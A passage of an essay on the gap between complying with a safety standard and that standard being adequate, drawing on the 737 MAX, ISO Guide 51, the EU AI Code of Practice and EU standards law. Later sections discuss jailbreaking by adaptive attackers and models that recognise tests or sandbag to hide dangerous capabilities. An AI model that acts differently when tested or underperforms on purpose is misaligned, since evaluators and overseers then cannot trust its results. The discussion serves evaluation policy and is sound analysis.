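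Even the expected result wouldn't completely refute the adequacy view. Some words seem to have both a descriptive sense and an evaluative one. A person who makes sculptures for a living is an artist in one sense, but a critic may say that he isn't really an artist, because his work lacks what art should have. Philosophers call these dual character concepts, although some think the words simply have two meanings. *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora* (Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen, 2023), a study of large collections of text, found that "truly" and "really" often bring out the evaluative side of an adjective. "Safety standard" is a noun phrase, but it may work similarly. S is a safety standard in the sense that a committee issued it under that name. Someone who learns about the dozen innocent questions may still protest that S isn't really a safety standard, and people will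 understand her.

### The argument from function

The best argument for the adequacy view starts from that protest. It goes back to an idea of Aristotle's, who wrote in *De Anima* that an eye that has lost its sight is an eye in name only, like an eye carved in stone. Applied to standards, the argument has three premises:

1. The function of a safety standard is to keep risk at an acceptable level.
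2. Whatever cannot perform the function of its kind belongs to that kind in name only.
3. An inadequate standard cannot perform the function of a safety standard.

It follows that an inadequate standard is a safety standard in name only, so a model that meets it has not met a safety standard.

The first premise is roughly right, as long as it allows that a safety standard can have other functions too. One objection to it is that standards do many things. S may give buyers a common measure for comparing models, spare developers from running a different test for each customer, or help a court decide who was careless, and it could do all of this at a level of risk that nobody should accept. But a standard for plug sizes does several of these things too, and nobody calls it a safety standard for that reason. A supporter of the argument can reasonably reply that the word "safety" identifies the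 function that matters.

The second premise is much weaker. A smoke alarm with a flat battery can't detect smoke, but it is still a smoke alarm, and its owner needs to know that it is one so that she can change the battery. An alarm that has never worked and never will, because its sensor is badly placed, is still a smoke alarm, though a badly designed one. Only something like an empty plastic shell, sold to landlords who want to look as if they have fitted alarms, fails to be a smoke alarm, because nobody ever tried to make it detect smoke.

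Standards seem to follow the same pattern. If S's committee tried to limit sabotage but overlooked the split-up questions, S is a bad safety standard. If the committee just wanted something harmless to point to, and wrote a standard whose only rule is that M must not print the word "sabotage", it was arguably never a safety standard. The adequacy view excludes far more than such shams. It also makes "inadequate safety standard" a contradiction, or at best a phrase like "toy gun", which doesn't describe a real gun. But critics need that phrase to say what is wrong with S and what the committee should repair.

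The third premise treats adequacy as all or nothing. S does guard against the saboteur who asks for everything in one message, and he may be the most common kind, so S reduces the risk, though not by enough. Adequacy also depends on circumstances. Suppose S was adequate last year, when no model could give useful answers to the split-up questions, and that today's models can. On the adequacy view, S has since stopped being a safety standard. A weak old model would then have stopped meeting a safety standard although neither the model nor the text of S had changed. A supporter may accept this and say that "meets a safety standard" always means meets one that is adequate now. But then B's certificate could become false because of another company's product, and B would need to follow the whole industry to know whether its statement was still true.

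The argument from function also doesn't count against the fulfilment view of "M complies with S", because M can comply with S even if S is a sham. The landlord's empty shell may satisfy every line of the seller's specification, and someone may need to know whether it does. At most, the argument limits when people may say that M meets a safety standard, and if the objection to the second premise is right, it rules this out only when S is a sham.

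### Bad standards and unjust laws

Legal philosophers have long argued about whether an unjust law is a law. The English jurist John Austin gave the classic positivist answer in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832): "The existence of law is one thing; its merit or demerit is another." For Austin, a law exists if the sovereign has commanded it, whether or not the sovereign should have. People who hold the fulfilment view think about standards in much the same way. They hold that whether S is in force depends on what its owner did, and whether M fulfils S depends on M.

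Joseph Raz gave positivism a better argument in *Authority, Law, and Morality* (1985). Suppose two people take a quarrel to an arbitrator. The arbitrator should weigh the reasons on both sides, but his decision helps them only if they can tell what it is without weighing those reasons again. Raz thought law works like this too, so people must be able to identify the law without asking what it ought to be. The argument fits S well. S's committee has argued about how much dangerous help is tolerable and has picked a ceiling. If B had to decide whether the ceiling was low enough before reporting that M was under it, B would be repeating the committee's work, and two certifiers with different attitudes to risk could give the same model different results.

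Inclusive positivists think Raz goes too far, and Hart sided with them in the postscript to the 1994 edition of *The Concept of Law*. They hold that a legal system may make moral merit a condition of legal validity, as a constitution does when it forbids cruel punishments, but that no system has to. A standard's owner can do something similar by requiring that a developer's safeguards be adequate. An assessor then has to judge adequacy to decide whether the standard is fulfilled, because the standard requires it. This doesn't make the adequacy view true in general, since another standard may contain no such clause.

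In the natural-law tradition, Augustine wrote that an unjust law seems to be no law at all. Read literally, his remark applies the adequacy view to statutes. John Finnis, a leading modern defender of the tradition, reads it less literally in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). He holds that a seriously unjust statute may be legally valid but is a defective example of law, much as the badly designed smoke alarm is a defective alarm, and that understanding law should start from sound examples. On this account, one can say that M complies with S even if S is a defective safety standard, and a supporter of the fulfilment view would agree.

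Ronald Dworkin's challenge is harder to accommodate. *The Model of Rules* (1967) discusses *Riggs v. Palmer*, an American case in which a young man murdered his grandfather to inherit under the old man's will. The will was valid under the statute, which contained no exception for murderers, but the court refused the grandson his inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that such principles were already part of the law, and later, in *Law's Empire* (1986), that judges find out what the law is by looking for the interpretation that best fits and justifies the legal record. An assessor who followed Dworkin would read S in light of its purpose. If S only said "dangerous request", she might well decide that a dozen questions with one obvious aim amount to one dangerous request, and that M fails.

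That is a good way to read a vague standard, and it may remove many apparent cases of compliance with a bad one. But the assessor would be finding that M doesn't fulfil S, properly understood, rather than that M fulfils S but S is too poor to count. And this S isn't vague on the point, because it says that the danger must be visible in a single message. To fail M anyway, she would have to replace that requirement with a better one. Judges sometimes have the authority to do something like that, but certification companies usually don't, and a developer who had built M to the published text would have a fair complaint.

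Voluntary standards differ from laws in that nobody is obliged to follow them. The dispute about unjust laws is heated in large part because people disagree about whether such laws must be obeyed and whether judges must enforce them. A developer who thinks S is bad can ignore it or do more than it requires, so there is less pressure to deny that S is a standard at all.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Investigators of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had to decide what had gone wrong with an officially compliant aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a false reading from a single sensor activated MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

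Several inquiries found fault with the rules and guidance. In February 2021 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. Indonesia's accident investigators reported in October 2019 that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction followed industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong. The same month, a review panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities warned that complying with every applicable rule doesn't necessarily ensure safety, because the rules may not cover every scenario.

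In its final report of September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives argued that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in less than five months, the regulatory system itself needed repair. This argument only works if the aircraft was literally compliant, not "compliant" in scare quotes, as a supporter of the adequacy view might read it. If the MAX had broken the rules, the crashes would have been a reason to enforce them, and much weaker evidence that they needed to change.

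The MAX did break one of them. It had two sensors of the kind that failed, and its approved design included a warning light for when they disagreed. A software error kept the light from working on most of the aircraft Boeing delivered, and Boeing knew this from 2017. The FAA told the House committee that no regulation had required the light, but that once it was part of the approved design, every aircraft had to have a working one. The Indonesian investigators listed the missing warning as a contributing factor in the first crash, because a working light could have helped mechanics find the faulty sensor.

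Investigators also criticised the evidence behind the finding of compliance. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots would cope if MCAS wrongly moved the tail surface. Boeing had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause this, so the test left out the many other cockpit alerts that such a failure sets off. The House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. The guidance assumed a response within about four seconds, and Boeing did not give the FAA the pilot's result.

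It is hard to say whether MCAS itself met the rules. US regulations required any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be extremely improbable. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as much less severe, because it expected pilots to recognise and counter it quickly. If the design is judged by what the pilots in the two crashes could do, it never met the regulation, and the FAA was wrong to find that it did. But if the guidance on pilots' reactions counts as part of the standard, the design may have met the standard, and the standard was bad. An assessor of M would face the same choice if S required M to be "safe to use" and an official guide told her to test that only with single messages.

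## Evaluative words inside safety standards, and the tests that apply them

Fulfilment is hard to separate from adequacy when a standard asks for something as general as "safe to use". How much B has to judge for itself depends on how the requirements are worded and what its tests can measure.

### Measuring risk and judging it

ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for committees that write standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a tolerable risk is "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". The guide treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms.

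Someone who calls a lathe safe makes two claims, one about how often and how badly it injures people, and one about whether that much injury is acceptable. William Lowrance argued in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976) that measuring risk is empirical work, while judging whether a risk is acceptable is a matter of personal and social values. Two engineers could agree on every injury figure for the lathe and still disagree about whether it is safe. Guide 51 calls the two steps risk analysis, which identifies hazards and estimates the risk, and risk evaluation, which determines whether the risk exceeds what is tolerable.

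Under Guide 51, the second step requires judgement, even though a survey could find out which risks a society accepts. The guide says that tolerable risk can also depend on cost, on suitability for the purpose and on the best balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, and a committee couldn't use a survey to decide how to weigh these. People may also have no settled attitude to a new danger, such as a model that helps saboteurs. The IEC, in its vocabulary entry on the safety of electricity storage systems, says that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case", so someone has to decide what counts as intolerable in each case.

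ISO/IEC also advise committees to avoid the adjective "safe" where they can, because the public tends to hear it as a promise of protection from every hazard. For example, they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". By that advice, M's developer should say that M refuses most sabotage requests, not that M is safe.

### A number or the word "appropriate"

Guide 51 tells standards committees to decide whether they will assess the risk themselves or leave it to the people who use the standard. A committee that assesses the risk can state the result as a number, such as the guide's example of a maximum stopping distance for a mobile machine travelling at 20 km/h. An inspector can then measure the stopping distance without judging how much risk of injury is tolerable, because the committee made that judgment when it chose the maximum.

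Suppose S works like this and lets M help with at most 1% of dangerous requests. Another standard, T, requires only that a developer have "appropriate safeguards against sabotage". B can apply S without an opinion on whether 1% is too much, but to apply T, B has to decide how much dangerous help is too much, as S's committee did when it set the 1% limit.

Guide 51 favours S's approach. It recommends verifiable performance values and advises committees to minimise subjective terms unless they define them. This lets developers know in advance what they must achieve. But a fixed number can go out of date as models improve, and under S everybody has to wait for the committee to revise the text, whereas an assessor applying T could take the improvement into account immediately. She could also fail M for answering the dozen innocent-looking questions.

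Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that general AI standards cannot set performance thresholds that make sense in every sector. A miss rate tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards specify methods and evidence, and that standards for each sector set the thresholds. This is harder to arrange for a frontier model, which may be moderating content and helping doctors at the same time.

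According to Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, the aviation industry limits failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours. That is about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. They found that AI developers instead mostly describe a catastrophic scenario to avoid, and seldom justify their thresholds or connect them to likelihood and severity. Applying the aviation limit still requires judgement about how severe a failure would be. The limit did not constrain MCAS in normal flight because Boeing rated an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic.

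S's ceiling also requires judgement. B has to decide how to score vague half-answers, and the committee has to specify which requests the 1% is calculated from.

### How a provider accepts risk under the Code

The EU's Code of Practice mostly follows the approach of T. Its Safety and Security chapter applies the word "appropriate" to tests, safeguards, safety margins and much else. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. Guide 51 recommends defining subjective terms, but this definition helps only a little, because an assessor who is unsure what is appropriate will be almost as unsure what is suitable.

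Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale risks that come with the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A provider that signs the Code must always consider four of them and must also look for others. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyber-attacks; manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers; and loss of human control over a model.

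Suppose M's developer signs the Code and assesses the risk of cyber-attacks, including attacks on a water company's control systems. It gathers background information, tests M and works out how M might contribute to an attack. Then it estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It may express these as a range of percentages and a range of euros, but the Code also allows a single word such as "moderate".

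The developer also needs criteria for accepting or rejecting the risk. For each of the four risks, it must define measurable tiers based on M's capabilities, including at least one that M has not yet reached. Suppose the developer sets the start of the next tier at 20 successes in 100 simulated attacks on a water plant. It must justify how this threshold ensures that the risk is acceptable. It must also add a safety margin, because its tests may have missed some of M's capabilities, M may improve later, or users may find a way around its filters. The developer chooses a margin of five, so it treats any model that succeeds at least 15 times as having reached the tier. M succeeds 12 times, so the developer goes ahead.

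Only the 12 is a measurement. The developer can use evidence, such as how far earlier tests underestimated its models, to choose the 20 and the five. But the choice also depends on how much extra danger to water supplies people should have to bear. A more cautious developer with the same evidence might set the line at 10 and hold M back until M had better safeguards.

| Step | What the provider can measure | What it has to judge |
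|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | What is known about M and similar models | Which risks matter, beyond the four the Code specifies |
| Test M | M's results | Whether the tests are appropriate |
| Estimate the risk | Probability and size of the harm, if the data are good enough | How to compare different kinds of harm |
| Set tiers | Which capabilities an attack would need | How much risk is acceptable |
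| Add a safety margin | Past errors in testing and failures of safeguards | How much room to leave for error |
| Decide whether to proceed | Whether M has reached a tier | Whether the overall risk is acceptable |

The word "evaluation" can cause confusion because it has two meanings. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, "risk evaluation" in risk-management standards means comparing a risk with the criteria for accepting it, whereas AI developers use "model evaluation" to mean testing a model. A developer who says that it has evaluated its model for cyber-attacks may only have tested the model, without comparing the risk with any criteria.

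The Code doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. A provider may proceed only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", and the provider makes that determination. On a narrow reading, a provider meets this requirement if it follows the procedure and concludes that the risks are acceptable. An assessor could check that from the paperwork without judging the risks. But then a self-serving conclusion would satisfy the Code just as well as a careful one, much as in Hart's game of "scorer's discretion", where the score is whatever the scorer decides.

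On a wider reading, the developer's conclusion must also be defensible. The text supports this reading better. Samwald and colleagues require appropriate tiers, an appropriate margin and a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and in their preamble they tell readers to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. On this reading, a developer that set its threshold at 95 successes out of 100 without a good reason would break the Code.

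To decide whether a developer fulfils the Code, an assessor may have to judge whether the developer's criteria are adequate, but she doesn't have to judge whether the Code itself is adequate. She might think that a good code would ban models like M and still find that M's developer has done everything this one requires. The Code makes a similar distinction when it requires a provider to assess, at least every 12 months after releasing a model, both whether it has followed its own framework and whether the framework is appropriate for its models' risks.

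The Code lets a provider skip certain duties for a new model that is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and must not create materially different dangers. A model can qualify as the reference if it was on the market before the chapter came out, and if the developer knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, even if nobody has ever judged those risks acceptable. This is close to Guide 51's idea that a tolerable risk is one that society accepts, except that the public may have known very little about the reference model's risks.

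### Two failures in 500 requests

Because S sets a numerical limit, B doesn't have to decide how much dangerous help is tolerable, but it still has to decide how sure it needs to be that M meets the limit. Suppose B draws 500 requests at random from a huge pool that S specifies, and M helps with two of them. The failure rate in the test is 0.4%, which is under the 1% ceiling. M's rate across the whole pool could be higher, because B may have been lucky with its sample.

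B can estimate how much higher the true rate might be by finding which rates would make such a good result unlikely. If M helped with about 1.25% of the requests in the pool, a sample of 500 would contain two failures or fewer only 5% of the time. With any higher rate, a result this good would be even rarer. Statisticians call 1.25% the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound. If B always calculates its bounds this way, at least 95% of them will be no lower than the true rate. This doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that M's true rate is below 1.25%.

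If M helps with a fraction *p* of the pool, the chance that it refuses *n* independent requests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 requests, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.99%. So 300 refusals in a row only just support the claim that M is under the ceiling, and a single failure would raise the upper bound on *p* to almost 1.6%.

S doesn't specify bounds, so it doesn't settle whether M passes with two failures in 500. B could use any of three decision rules. For each rule, the last two columns of the table give the chance that B would pass a model whose true failure rate is half the ceiling, and one whose true failure rate is 1.5 times the ceiling.

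| Decision rule | Most failures allowed in 500 | Passes a model at 0.5% | Passes a model at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass if the rate in the test is at most 1% | 5 | 96% | 24% |
| Pass only if the upper bound is at most 1% | 1 | 29% | 0.5% |
| Fail only if the 95% lower bound is above 1% | 9 | over 99.9% | 78% |

M passes under the first and third rules and fails under the second. The first rule passes almost a quarter of models that are well over the ceiling. The second rule hardly ever passes such models, but it rejects about seven in ten that are comfortably under the ceiling. B can't use statistics to decide which mistake is worse, because that depends on how bad it would be to release a model that helps saboteurs too often, compared with keeping a good one off the market. S's committee probably thought it had settled this when it chose 1%, but a certifier free to choose the rule can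 make the ceiling much stricter or looser in practice.

More testing helps. With 5,000 requests, the second rule would pass the model at 0.5% about 99% of the time and would almost never pass the one at 1.5%. If a model were very close to the ceiling, it would still be hard to tell whether it was above or below it with any number of requests that B could realistically run.

### Guard bands

People who measure lengths and weights have had this problem for much longer. JCGM 106, a guide that the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology published in 2012, separates the limit in the requirement from the limit that the tester applies. The gap between them is called a guard band. If a shaft may be at most 10 mm thick and the gauge can be wrong by 0.1 mm, a cautious inspector accepts shafts only up to 9.9 mm. The customer is then unlikely to receive one that is too thick, but the manufacturer has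 to scrap some good ones. The inspector could instead accept shafts up to 10.1 mm, which protects the manufacturer but makes the customer more likely to receive a shaft that is too thick. If the inspector uses no guard band and accepts shafts up to 10 mm, the customer and the manufacturer share the risk of a wrong decision.

B's second rule is a guard band of the first kind, because B accepts at most one failure in 500, or 0.2%, when the requirement is 1%. The developer's safety margin under the Code has a similar purpose, but the developer has much less information for setting it. An inspector can find out how large a gauge's errors usually are, whereas M's developer has to allow for future improvements in M and for tricks that nobody has tried yet.

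A committee can write the decision rule into the standard so that the evaluator doesn't get to choose it. Bisconti and Galisai say that standards can require confidence intervals for safety-relevant results and a report of how much those results vary between runs. They also want providers to decide in advance which changes to a system require a new evaluation. The rule for passing and failing should also be fixed before the test, because otherwise the evaluator could see the failures and then choose a rule that passes a paying client.

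### When attackers adapt

The calculations assume that B's requests are independent. Suppose B wrote only 50 basic requests and worded each one ten ways. If M refuses one version, it will probably refuse the other nine, so B may have little more evidence than 50 requests would give. The upper bound after 50 refusals in a row is almost 6%.

They also depend on the assumption that the requests M receives in use resemble the pool. But a saboteur who is refused tries different wording, and once he finds wording that works, he can use it every time or publish it. M might then help with nearly every dangerous request it receives, even though M hasn't changed and B's figures were correct for the pool. A machine's stopping distance is easier to certify because nobody is searching for a floor where its brakes fail.

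Samwald and colleagues deal with this by making the tests adversarial. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous behaviour as the attackers in the scenario the provider is considering. They must also test the safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaking, which uses prompts that get round a model's refusals. Adversarial testing is much more informative than sending random requests, but it doesn't produce a percentage with a confidence bound. If skilled attackers spend a month on M and fail, B has learned that a month of those people's work wasn't enough. Someone still has to decide which attackers M should withstand.

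### What public benchmarks cover

B also needs tests of the right things. Developers often report results on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) investigated how many of these questions relate to the risks in the Code. They selected five popular benchmarks after reviewing documents published by five large developers, then added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions, more than half of them from MMLU, which tests academic and professional knowledge.

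Experts labelled 597 of the questions with the capabilities and tendencies from the Code that each one tested. Prandi and colleagues compared three language models' labels with the experts' and used the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

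More than 100,000 questions tested whether a model makes things up, but only 31 tested offensive cyber skills, 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and five tested autonomy. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research. Prandi and colleagues also grouped the questions under the Code's four specified risks.

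| Risk | Questions | Share of all questions | What most of them test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Making things up, and social bias |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | General tendencies to cause harm or ignore the law |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | A general tendency to ignore the law |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Misalignment, mainly through questions about ethical theory |

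They chose the grouping themselves, because the Code doesn't say which capabilities and tendencies belong to which risk. It makes the coverage of manipulation look far better than it is. Only 642 questions directly test manipulation, persuasion or deception. Most of the rest are factual questions, included because a wrong answer counts as making something up. A model could do well on all of those and still be very good at persuading people to hand over their savings.

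The smallest counts are less reliable than they look. If only 17 of almost 195,000 questions concern such weapons, the experts' 597 probably included none, so the comparison with the experts is weak evidence of how well Gemini recognises those questions. The six benchmarks also leave out one from SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, although Prandi and colleagues list it among those that OpenAI and Anthropic use. They also acknowledge that developers commission specialised and often confidential tests. Despite these weaknesses, I find their main conclusion convincing. They argue that public benchmarks aren't enough on their own to show that a provider has assessed systemic risks as the Code requires, and exam questions can't show whether a model can break into a network, however many it answers.

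### Models that recognise tests

A model may detect that it is in a specialised test and behave better than it would with a real user. It may also do worse on purpose to hide a dangerous capability, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code counts such underperformance as a form of deception and requires testers to minimise the risk of it. It also requires tests to have external validity, meaning that their results are a usable guide to how the model behaves outside the tests.

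If M could recognise B's tests, B could not use the earlier calculations to estimate how often M fails on other requests. Suppose M refuses every request that looks like a test and helps with 5% of the others. B could send 50,000 test-like requests, see no failures and calculate an upper bound of 0.006%. That bound would be correct for requests that look like tests, and sending more of them would lower it without revealing the 5% failure rate on the others.

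NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, published in late September 2026, reports that evaluators are worried about how much test results can show. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that people are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, said it was very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific test settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who was also a vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups, said that each step from a single model to a system and then to several agents adds sources of variation to the results.

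These informed opinions don't show how often models recognise tests or how much their behaviour changes when they do. Some are more positive. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to serve a long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another research nonprofit, considers evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about its models' safety.

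Evaluators are also short of time. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before the public release, and that SecureBio cut back its assessment and ended up with only four. A voluntary standard adopted by several evaluation organisations says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The Code also gives 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. This is an example, not a minimum, so an assessor who found that a provider had allowed only four would still have to decide whether that was appropriate.

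## How EU law judges the adequacy of standards and codes

Under EU law, the European Commission, the EU's executive, is mainly responsible for judging whether standards and codes are themselves good enough. Other people then decide whether a particular product meets them, so an assessor who applies the Code of Practice doesn't have to judge the Code's adequacy.

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose models. Suppose an engineering firm builds a system, W, on top of M, a general-purpose model that other customers may use to write emails. W monitors a city's water supply and closes a valve when it detects contamination. The Act classes W as a high-risk AI system because its purpose is to protect people's health in the supply of water. European committees are writing harmonised standards for systems such as W, while M's developer can use the Code.

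### How a standard reaches the Official Journal

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly stated "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. In February 2026, the European Commission explained how this works for AI in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions.

The Commission starts by sending a request to one or more of Europe's three recognised standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. It sent CEN and CENELEC a request on AI in 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, and replaced it with an amended one in 2025. According to the Commission's FAQ, the request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity.

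CEN and CENELEC then draft the standards in a joint committee called JTC 21, which experts join through their national standards bodies. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they don't write the standards or vote on them. A finished draft normally goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone interested can comment, and then a formal vote by the national members.

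The Commission assesses the resulting standard. It can hire outside consultants for this, but for the AI standards it has chosen to use its own staff, who follow the same checklist. A standard should agree with EU law, leave no room for arbitrary choices, and contain tests that others can reproduce. By these criteria S, with its 1% ceiling, would probably do better than T, which requires only "appropriate safeguards". In a trial review in February 2025, about a dozen officials went through all the drafts and found several problems, including the level of detail in the technical requirements.

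If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. It can exclude part of the standard from the reference. In 2015, for example, it cited a standard for earth-moving machinery but excluded part of a clause on how well the driver can see, because that part did not meet the law's safety requirements.

The Commission checks whether a product that fulfils a standard would also fulfil the legal requirements the standard is meant to cover. It told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard matches the law and its drafters followed the proper procedure. A standard could therefore pass this check and still be inadequate if the law itself tolerated too much risk.

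Some of the AI Act's requirements also contain evaluative terms. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". A standard can describe a good procedure for making that judgement, and the Commission can approve the procedure, but the engineering firm still has to decide whether W's remaining risk is acceptable.

### A rejected standard and its replacement

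The Commission has already rejected ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard, as a way to cover Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It found "foundational differences" in how the two documents define risk and in what their management systems are for. ISO's management standards usually define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include a threat to the company's own sales. The Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm.

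The Commission judged 42001 for only one use, so its finding doesn't make 42001 a bad standard. A company that holds a 42001 certificate still fulfils 42001, but it can't use the certificate to show that it fulfils Article 17.

CEN and CENELEC wrote a new standard instead. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* reports that they adopted it on 12 July 2026 as EN 18286:2026. Adoption alone has no legal effect under the AI Act. Following EN 18286 gives providers the presumption of conformity only once the Commission has assessed the standard and cited it in the Official Journal.

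The standards were already very late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures, agreed in October 2025, that aimed to make them available by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the two bodies would skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. So if somebody pointed out a serious gap during the enquiry, such as the split-up questions that S missed, the committee could publish the standard first and fix it later. This makes the Commission's own assessment more important, since it might be the last chance to catch the gap before the standard has legal effect.

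### What the presumption covers

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, if a high-risk system meets a standard cited by the Commission, authorities must presume that it also meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. If the standard covers only robustness, for example, authorities need not presume that the system meets the Act's requirement for human oversight. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's articles, so a provider can see which requirements the presumption covers.

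R remains voluntary. The engineering firm could ignore it and show in some other way that W is robust, but it would have to persuade the authorities without the presumption.

When a manufacturer relies on cited standards, the presumption of conformity moves the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to disprove conformity. The Commission's public answers describe it this way, but its reply to the Ombudsman went too far in saying that such manufacturers are "automatically deemed compliant" with the law. The authorities can show that W doesn't meet R, perhaps because the firm tested it badly. Or they can accept that W meets R and show that it still isn't robust enough for the Act, because R has a gap.

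When a national authority finds that an AI system breaks the rules, Article 79 of the EU AI Act requires the authority to say whether a shortcoming in a harmonised standard was the cause. If it was, Article 81 requires the Commission to reconsider the standard.

The citation officially recognises R, not W, which is a difficulty for the recognition view. R keeps its official status until the Commission changes it, but in the meantime an authority can still show that W doesn't fulfil the Act.

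### Objections and substitutes

Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that a harmonised standard doesn't entirely satisfy the legal requirements it is supposed to cover. Companies and campaign groups can't lodge an objection, so they have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do it. The Commission consults experts and decides. If it hasn't yet cited the standard, it can refuse to, or cite it with a restriction. If it has already cited the standard, it can keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

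Suppose a model meets a harmonised standard and is therefore presumed to comply with the law. If a member state objects to the standard and the Commission withdraws its reference from the Official Journal, the model loses that presumption, although nobody has changed the model and it meets the standard as well as it did before. The objection procedure works because people can say that a model meets a standard and that the standard is not good enough, as the fulfilment view allows.

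The Commission can also write its own technical rules, called common specifications, under Article 41. It may do so only if it expects no suitable standard to be cited within a reasonable time and the standards bodies have refused its request, missed the deadline, delivered something that doesn't match the request, or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. Common specifications carry the same presumption as cited standards, but they are harder to depart from because a provider who doesn't follow them must justify its alternative as at least equivalent.

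The Commission would then both choose the requirements and decide whether they match the law. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to do this for AI and might fill the gaps with guidance. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that did not satisfy the Act.

### Private documents with legal effects

A standard written by a committee of private experts can have legal consequences. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this in *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), decided in October 2016. An Irish builder had bought crushed rock to lay under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can make it swell, and the floors cracked. The contract required the rock to meet the Irish version of a harmonised standard, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the EU Court could interpret such a standard.

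The Court said that it could interpret the standard because the standard formed part of EU law. A private body had written it, but the Commission had requested and supervised the work, and EU legislation gave the standard legal effects once the Commission had published a reference to it. The Commission concluded from the ruling that it had to monitor the drafting of such standards in detail and check the final text before citing it.

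Under EU construction law at the time, a product that met the standard was presumed fit for use. The Court also held that this presumption did not bind an Irish judge deciding, under Irish sales law, whether the rock was of merchantable quality or fit for its purpose. An official judgement that a standard is good enough for one law therefore doesn't necessarily settle whether it is good enough for another.

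In 2024, the Court also ruled that the public's interest in reading harmonised standards can override the copyright that standards bodies claim in them. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had brought the case to get access to four standards on toys and nickel. The Commission argues that the ruling covers only standards it has cited, and so not the drafts, minutes and agendas of JTC 21. The Court hasn't decided that point.

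### The complaint about who drafts the AI standards

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about JTC 21. It argued that a few large companies dominate the committee, that the public can't find out whom the experts work for, and that the Commission should apply the membership and conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2025).

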